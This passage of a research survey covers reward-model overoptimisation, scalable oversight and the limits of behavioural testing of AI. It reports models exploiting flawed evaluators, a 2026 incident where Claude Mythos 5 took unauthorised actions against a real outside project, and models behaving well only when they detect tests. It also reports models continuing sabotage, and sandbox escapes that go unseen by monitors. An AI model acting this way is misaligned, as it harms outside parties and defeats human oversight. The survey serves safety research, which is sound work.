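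They also trained language models by reinforcement learning instead of picking among finished answers. The curve then had a different form, R = d(α − β log d), and true reward peaked at a much larger KL, so KL is not a fair way to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by the small reward model's score.

The effect of capability depended on which part of the system was larger. Larger reward models had a lower β and a higher peak in true reward. In the invented example, halving β would double the best true reward and move the peak from 43 answers to about 180,000. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to overoptimisation. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. That comparison covered only two sizes, so it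 is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

### How much data a stronger optimiser needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

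Their theory explains why true reward at first rises with the square root of KL. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of n answers beats the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and picking it costs a KL of about log n. The gain is therefore about √(2 × KL). The data set a limit of their own, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing learned from them can do better than picking the best of those. Together, the two limits give:

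gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let KL grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Even a large increase in data therefore helps only a little, as going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

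The highest true reward in the experiments closely followed this square root, and the pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. The evidence against growth in proportion to log M is weaker, because log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well (0.990 against 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The theory also explains the rise and limit in true reward better than the fall. If a reward model scored every answer by its expected true reward given the data, true reward would level off under stronger optimisation but never fall. The fall must therefore come from reward models that are worse than their data allow.

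### Ways to reduce overoptimisation

One remedy is to average several reward models. If each gives top marks to a different 1% of buggy programs, a program that one model overrates will usually get a lower average score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in Gao and colleagues' setting, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why it works. The 2026 paper also shows that the effect of a reward model's errors grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour is relaxed. But averaging does little when every reward model overrates the same buggy program. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it.

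Another remedy is to optimise less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* presents a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that samples a random number of answers. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected score. The method gives designers fine control over how hard they optimise, but they still need evidence of where true reward peaks.

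Developers can also collect new comparisons as the system's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the true reward. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round.

### Abrupt failures in abler agents

Because Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, a few measurements of true reward could warn a developer that the peak is near. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases with much less warning. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured how much true reward the agents earned. Because they wrote these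 rewards by hand, the experiment tests what optimisers do with a wrong reward, not how a learner might arrive at one.

In one traffic task, the true aim was short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller agents let their car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose that all 20 cars would travel at 90 km/h if the agent's car merged, and that the other 19 would travel at 100 km/h if it stopped. Stopping raises the average speed from 90 to 95 km/h and so earns a higher reward, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

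Under five of the nine flawed rewards, true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of these it dropped suddenly at a certain size. Training for longer, acting more precisely and observing more accurately also tended to lower true reward in the tasks where the researchers varied them. In the Atari game, however, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully as they grew larger, and their true score rose too.

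In most of the tasks, the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, including some where the agent ended up doing harm. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a strong optimiser will find. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a smaller, trusted one. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

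These agents were tiny by current standards, but *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold in language models. In the environment it studied, models began to exploit a flawed evaluator only once they were large enough to predict, when probed, what it would accept. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, base models from three families exploited it 45–50% of the time. Versions trained to follow instructions predicted the evaluator better, but their safety training could partly suppress the exploitation. A test that counts only visible exploitation could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

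This result revises the finding that a larger language model did not overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risk grows directly with capability. The experiments support a more limited claim, since the outcome depends on the flaw, and a better reward model can offset a stronger optimiser.

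### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives reward models 1,865 prompts on topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the paper scored 84%.

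For best-of-n, the benchmark predicted later performance well. When 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to questions from other tests, the correlation between their benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87. But choosing among 16 answers is mild optimisation, with a KL of only 1.84. In the invented example above, true reward would still be rising at that point.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model that initially averaged 54 on a set of tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 50 to 69 mostly raised that average to about 60. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different model than the one being trained, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The researchers reported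 the best result from each training run, which is sensible for choosing a product but leaves out any later decline in performance. The study therefore provides little evidence about which reward models would resist overoptimisation.

Prediction is harder still when people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for a particular user. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking in reinforcement learning. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these figures match multiples of 1/35 after rounding, as they would if the researchers had ranked only six reward models. With so few models, the estimates would be very imprecise.

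### Simulated people make only the mistakes their designer chose

The main limit of known-answer tests is that the experimenter also decides how the simulated person behaves. If that person is Boltzmann-rational, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality starts with the correct behavioural model, so it may pass easily and still infer real people's preferences wrongly. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers can see differences between human data and data simulated under the standard assumptions.

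The experiments on overoptimisation share this weakness. Gao and colleagues' gold model never chose the answer it rated lower. Aouad and colleagues added mistakes, but these were independent of one another and became rarer as the difference between the answers grew. Real raters, however, may all make the same mistake. Suppose 101 people compare two programs and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent. But if a hidden bug makes each of them 60% likely to choose the worse program, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people will make the wrong answer look more certain.

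Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want. Their curves show what happens when a reward model fails to match its labels, so the problem is probably worse than the curves show when the labels are wrong too. Designers can add known biases to the simulation, as Chan and colleagues did, but they can't add biases that nobody has thought of.

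A partial safeguard is to have separate teams design the simulated person and the learner, so that the learner cannot be built around the mistakes the simulated person will make. A learner that cannot handle simple invented mistakes is unlikely to handle the more complicated ones that people make, though passing such a test would not prove that it understands people.

### Giving real people a goal

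Experimenters can also give real people a goal and let them make their own mistakes. Researchers did this with *Lunar Lander* players and with people who built a Minecraft house from a blueprint, so they knew the right answer without inventing the errors.

The answer is known only if people adopt the goal they are given. Someone building a house from a blueprint may also want to finish quickly, try out the controls or please the experimenter. Experimental economists reduce this problem by paying participants according to how well they achieve the assigned goal. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards what they were trying to do, and check whether the payment changed their behaviour.

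It would help to assign participants unusual goals, because a language model trained on a great deal of text about what people generally like may guess that someone wants coffee without learning anything from their behaviour. If the experimenter pays half the participants to collect coffee and the other half to collect something that few people would choose, the model has to rely on their behaviour. The experimenter could then give the same recordings to learners of increasing ability, and give the rewards they infer to optimisers of increasing strength, adding new rooms or obstacles to test whether the inferences still hold. No published experiment appears to combine all of this.

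A related approach starts from a task whose measure of success is known. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* considers tasks whose true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Machines learn slowly from such a reward, so people often write a more detailed substitute. An experimenter can check the substitute against the true reward, but this tests how well people describe a goal, not what a machine can infer from watching them pursue it.

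Assigned goals are also simpler than most of what people want. An experimenter can ask a participant to follow a blueprint for an hour, but cannot assign a lifelong friendship or mixed feelings about moving abroad. People also rarely struggle with temptation over a goal they were given ten minutes earlier. These experiments can therefore show how a learner handles human misjudgements and slips, but they reveal much less about whether it can recognise what matters to someone whose wishes conflict.

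## Tests of systems that their examiners cannot easily judge

An experimenter who pays someone to collect coffee can easily check whether a machine has inferred the right goal. Suppose a violinist with a tremor asks an AI system which of two drugs to take. The right answer depends on medical facts that she doesn't know, and on how much she would give up to keep playing, which nobody else knows. If the system has more medical knowledge than anyone who could grade it, graders have no answer key and may simply prefer the recommendation that sounds better. Researchers have therefore looked for present-day situations that resemble this one, but where somebody can later find out the right answer.

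### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

Cotra (2021) proposed a test called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The name refers to the model's place between two groups of people, one that knows less than it does and one that knows more. The first group, the non-experts, try to get the best answers they can from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade those answers. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise systems that know more than any human, and who will have no experts to grade the answers.

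Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran a simple test of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered hard exam questions, and questions about long texts they had too little time to read, while chatting with a language model they knew to be unreliable. The questions already had accepted answers, so the study did not need expert graders. People who used the model did better than either the model alone or people alone, so they must have caught some of its errors on subjects they knew little about, though the model was not trying to mislead them.

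In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one.

Results are worse when the gap in ability is large. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and measured the gap in Elo points, the scale that ranks chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would be expected to take 91% of the available points in their games. For a system 400 points above its overseer, the researchers estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate and 10% of the time in a game of spotting a backdoor hidden in code. These estimates already allow for a chain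 of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger one.

The questions in all these tests have factual answers, but answers about preferences are harder to grade. A panel of neurologists might mark the first drug as correct because it works better for most patients, while the violinist, once she understood both drugs, would choose the second because it keeps her hands steady. The panel would mark down a system that correctly inferred her choice. The best available judge of a person's preferences is that person after she has learned what the experts know, though even then her judgement may depend on how they explained it.

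### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The small model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a much larger model trains on those labels. The small model stands in for future human supervisors and the large one for the system they cannot fully judge. The researchers compared the result with the large model's score after training on correct labels, which is its ceiling:

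share of the gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student can beat its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task, so that the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. The supervisor's mistakes may also be harder to imitate than its correct labels, if the mistakes follow no pattern the student can learn.

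On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the performance gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for trusting its own confident answers. Plain training on weak labels did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to inferring preferences, where it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Later work by Wen and colleagues (2025), *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor by having a model search for labels that were consistent and helped predict one another. On several tasks, including judging which of two replies was more helpful, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowd workers' labels. But when the researchers invented a person who liked poems that mention the sun, the method did no better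 than guessing. It can draw out ideas of helpfulness that the model has already learned from text, but not one person's unusual taste.

In 2026, Anthropic had copies of its Claude model search for better weak-to-strong methods, an experiment it described in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and the copies eventually recovered 97%. The copies' best method recovered 94% on new mathematics data and 47% on new programming data, but it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training one of its commercial models. The search also scored every attempt against correct labels, which future supervisors will not have.

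The small model may also be a poor stand-in for people. Its mistakes can look haphazard to a stronger model, whereas people's mistakes follow patterns that a large model can learn from the human writing in its training data. If raters regularly miss hidden bugs in clean-looking programs, "produce what raters approve of" fits every label, while "produce working software" fits only most of them. Training therefore favours the first rule in a student model capable of learning it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of its supervisor.

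### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Greater capability may solve much of the problem, since a system that knows more about medicine may also know more about what a violinist wants from treatment. Barnett (2023) argued a version of this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Some researchers had long worried that nobody could write down a function that judges outcomes roughly as people do. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already describe and apply ordinary human judgements about as well as most people. Developers could therefore use such a model as the function, and Barnett thought this should make those researchers more optimistic.

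Several of them, including Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that they had always expected advanced systems to understand human wishes. They thought the hard part was getting a system to act on those wishes. A model can contain a good estimate of someone's reward function and still follow a policy that ignores it. Barnett answered that he meant a function people could consult and use, which is more than an understanding internal to the machine. Such a function is a real advance, but even if it answers questions sensibly, it may still fail when a strong optimiser searches for its errors, as with overoptimised reward models.

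In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing models on cybersecurity exercises when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against an outside software project unrelated to the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, all with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

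Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes, each suggesting or stating that the person in charge of the project was real and had no part in the exercise. After about four such statements, the model usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

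This supports Barnett's critics, because only asking the model about harm would have given little warning of what it did. But this is weaker evidence that the model knew it was doing harm, because it often reasoned during the task that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the clearly invalid arguments they found all supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that the cause is training that favours finishing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

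Because a model's answers can differ from its actions, a developer could also use Barnett's function to check planned actions, by asking a separate copy of the model about each one and blocking those it calls harmful. In this case, that would have worked only if the copy had better information, since Mythos 5 was more likely to answer wrongly without the added statements. The gap between answers and actions also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the replay often went ahead even though they answered that this would harm real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in only three.

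### What a passed test leaves open

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each attempted the most serious unauthorised step. They also classified the reasons models gave for stopping short of it.

| Model | Attempted the most serious step | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
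| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 scored the same, but if their stated reasons are reasonably accurate, GPT-5.5 might behave worse where the obstacles are smaller. The models generated these reasons themselves, and the researchers had no independent way to check them.

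Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can know about a system's choices in settings where it has not been tested. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions where it was trained and always picks the action it expects to be best. They also assume that the observer can see how well each action turns out by the system's own standard. An observer usually knows less than this about a person, whose reward remains ambiguous even after unlimited observation.

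In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two patients in five have good blood pressure, and of these, half recover with A and all recover with B. Doctors now want to use the system for people who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The training data don't show how the other three patients in five would respond if their blood pressure were good, so the system could predict anything about them and may not choose B as we might expect. If it predicts that they would all recover with B and none with A, B's predicted recovery rate across all patients is 80 percentage points higher than A's. If it predicts the reverse for them, B's rate is 40 points lower. Both predictions fit everything the observer has seen.

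When the choice of treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, and the system has no other information about the patient, the test for ruling out A is simple:

(share of cases already like the new setting × B's observed advantage in them) − share of other cases > 0

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, the result would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the observer could be certain that the system would not choose A. Tests are therefore most informative when they resemble the setting where people will use the system. Bellot and colleagues also prove that nobody can work out from behaviour alone how harmful a system believes its decisions to be, which is one of the things Järviniemi and colleagues most wanted to know about Mythos 5.

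The problem is worse if the system can tell a test from real use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers two systems, one that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. If both behave the same way in every test, no analysis of the results can tell them apart, however long the testing continues. The second system need not intend to deceive anyone, since it may have learned good behaviour only in situations that look like tests.

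To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied that it was an evaluation. Because the training aimed at this result, the experiment does not show how often models learn to behave this way on their own.

The argument is strongest when the system recognises every test. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system behaves well only in tests. If it would recognise them all, the chance is still 10% after 1,000 passes. If it would fail to recognise one test in 100 and misbehave in each of those, it would have about a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000, so a clean record would practically rule out such a system. But a system that misbehaves in only one of every 1,000 tests it fails to recognise has about a 99% chance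 of a clean record. Imperfect recognition therefore helps examiners only if the system misbehaves fairly often in the tests it doesn't recognise.

### How often models suspect a test

In 2% of its runs in the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its alignment was being tested. The newer Claude models, which misbehaved much less, considered it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether those models are better behaved or better at noticing tests.

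In December 2026, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

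A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. The 96% figure would also be more informative alongside the rate for ordinary work. If Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion would not help it distinguish tests from real use, and any caution that came with the suspicion would be present in both.

Anthropic's own audits use a narrower measure. Investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an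 estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, and UK AISI built a tool that does this by imitating the environments in which companies use models. Results also depend on where a test starts. In tests reported in April 2026, UK AISI found no model that sabotaged safety research unprompted. When the researchers started models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

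However, realism has become hard to maintain. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated cybersecurity runs, its output correctly described the tool results as fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left the model out of their replay of the July case. Its 32% in the table is hard to interpret because it may have attempted the step while treating the whole situation as fake, although the step was still outside its instructions.

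The July test was realistic in the most important respect because it used the real internet, but this also meant the model could reach people who had never agreed to take part. Examiners can use real records and software to make a simulation convincing, but they cannot safely give a system a real opportunity to do serious harm. If a system misbehaves only when the stakes are high, the most informative test may therefore be too dangerous to run.

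### Watching systems in use

Developers can also monitor a system while people use it, often by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. This shows how the system behaves in actual use, the setting that matters, and a monitor can sometimes stop an action before it does damage. But monitoring is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

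凤凰网科技 gives several of the institute's figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning would have nothing to read in such cases. Researchers also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for running them safely, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. 凤凰网科技 adds that the institute still considers monitoring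 useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

Monitors also face the difficulty described at the start of this section, because they have to recognise a bad action when they see one, and persuasive reasoning can mislead them as it can mislead a person. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from a similar incident of its own, that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's invalid reasoning appeared to justify it. It is also easier to catch a machine that breaks into a system than one that recommends the wrong drug to a violinist, because in the second case the record may show nothing unusual except a poor guess about what she wanted.

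### Reading the goal inside the model

Examiners could avoid relying on behaviour if they could read a model's estimate of the user's goal from its internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a chatbot's internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social class. They showed that changing the estimate changed the chatbot's answers. A user's goal is harder to read than their age, since researchers need training examples in which they already know the goal, and a probe trained on requests for coffee may not work for someone struggling to choose between two drugs.

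Examiners who had looked inside Mythos 5 might have found an accurate representation of what its testers wanted and still not have known whether the model would respect those wishes. They would also need to find the objective the model itself was pursuing. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether people can do this. The researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and to conceal this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. The successful teams used both, so the result does not show that the internals alone would have been enough.

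Examiners with access to a model's internals can also test more directly whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. They can look for the pattern of activity that represents being tested, suppress it and run the same test again. If the behaviour gets worse, the earlier good result depended at least partly on the model recognising the test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI companies, notes that evaluators have already used this kind of steering on Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that outside examiners need enough access to do it themselves. Suppressing one pattern may leave others in place or disturb the model in unrelated ways, so unchanged behaviour would be only moderately reassuring. But the test would give an estimate of how much recognition affects behaviour, which cheema found missing from Anthropic's report.
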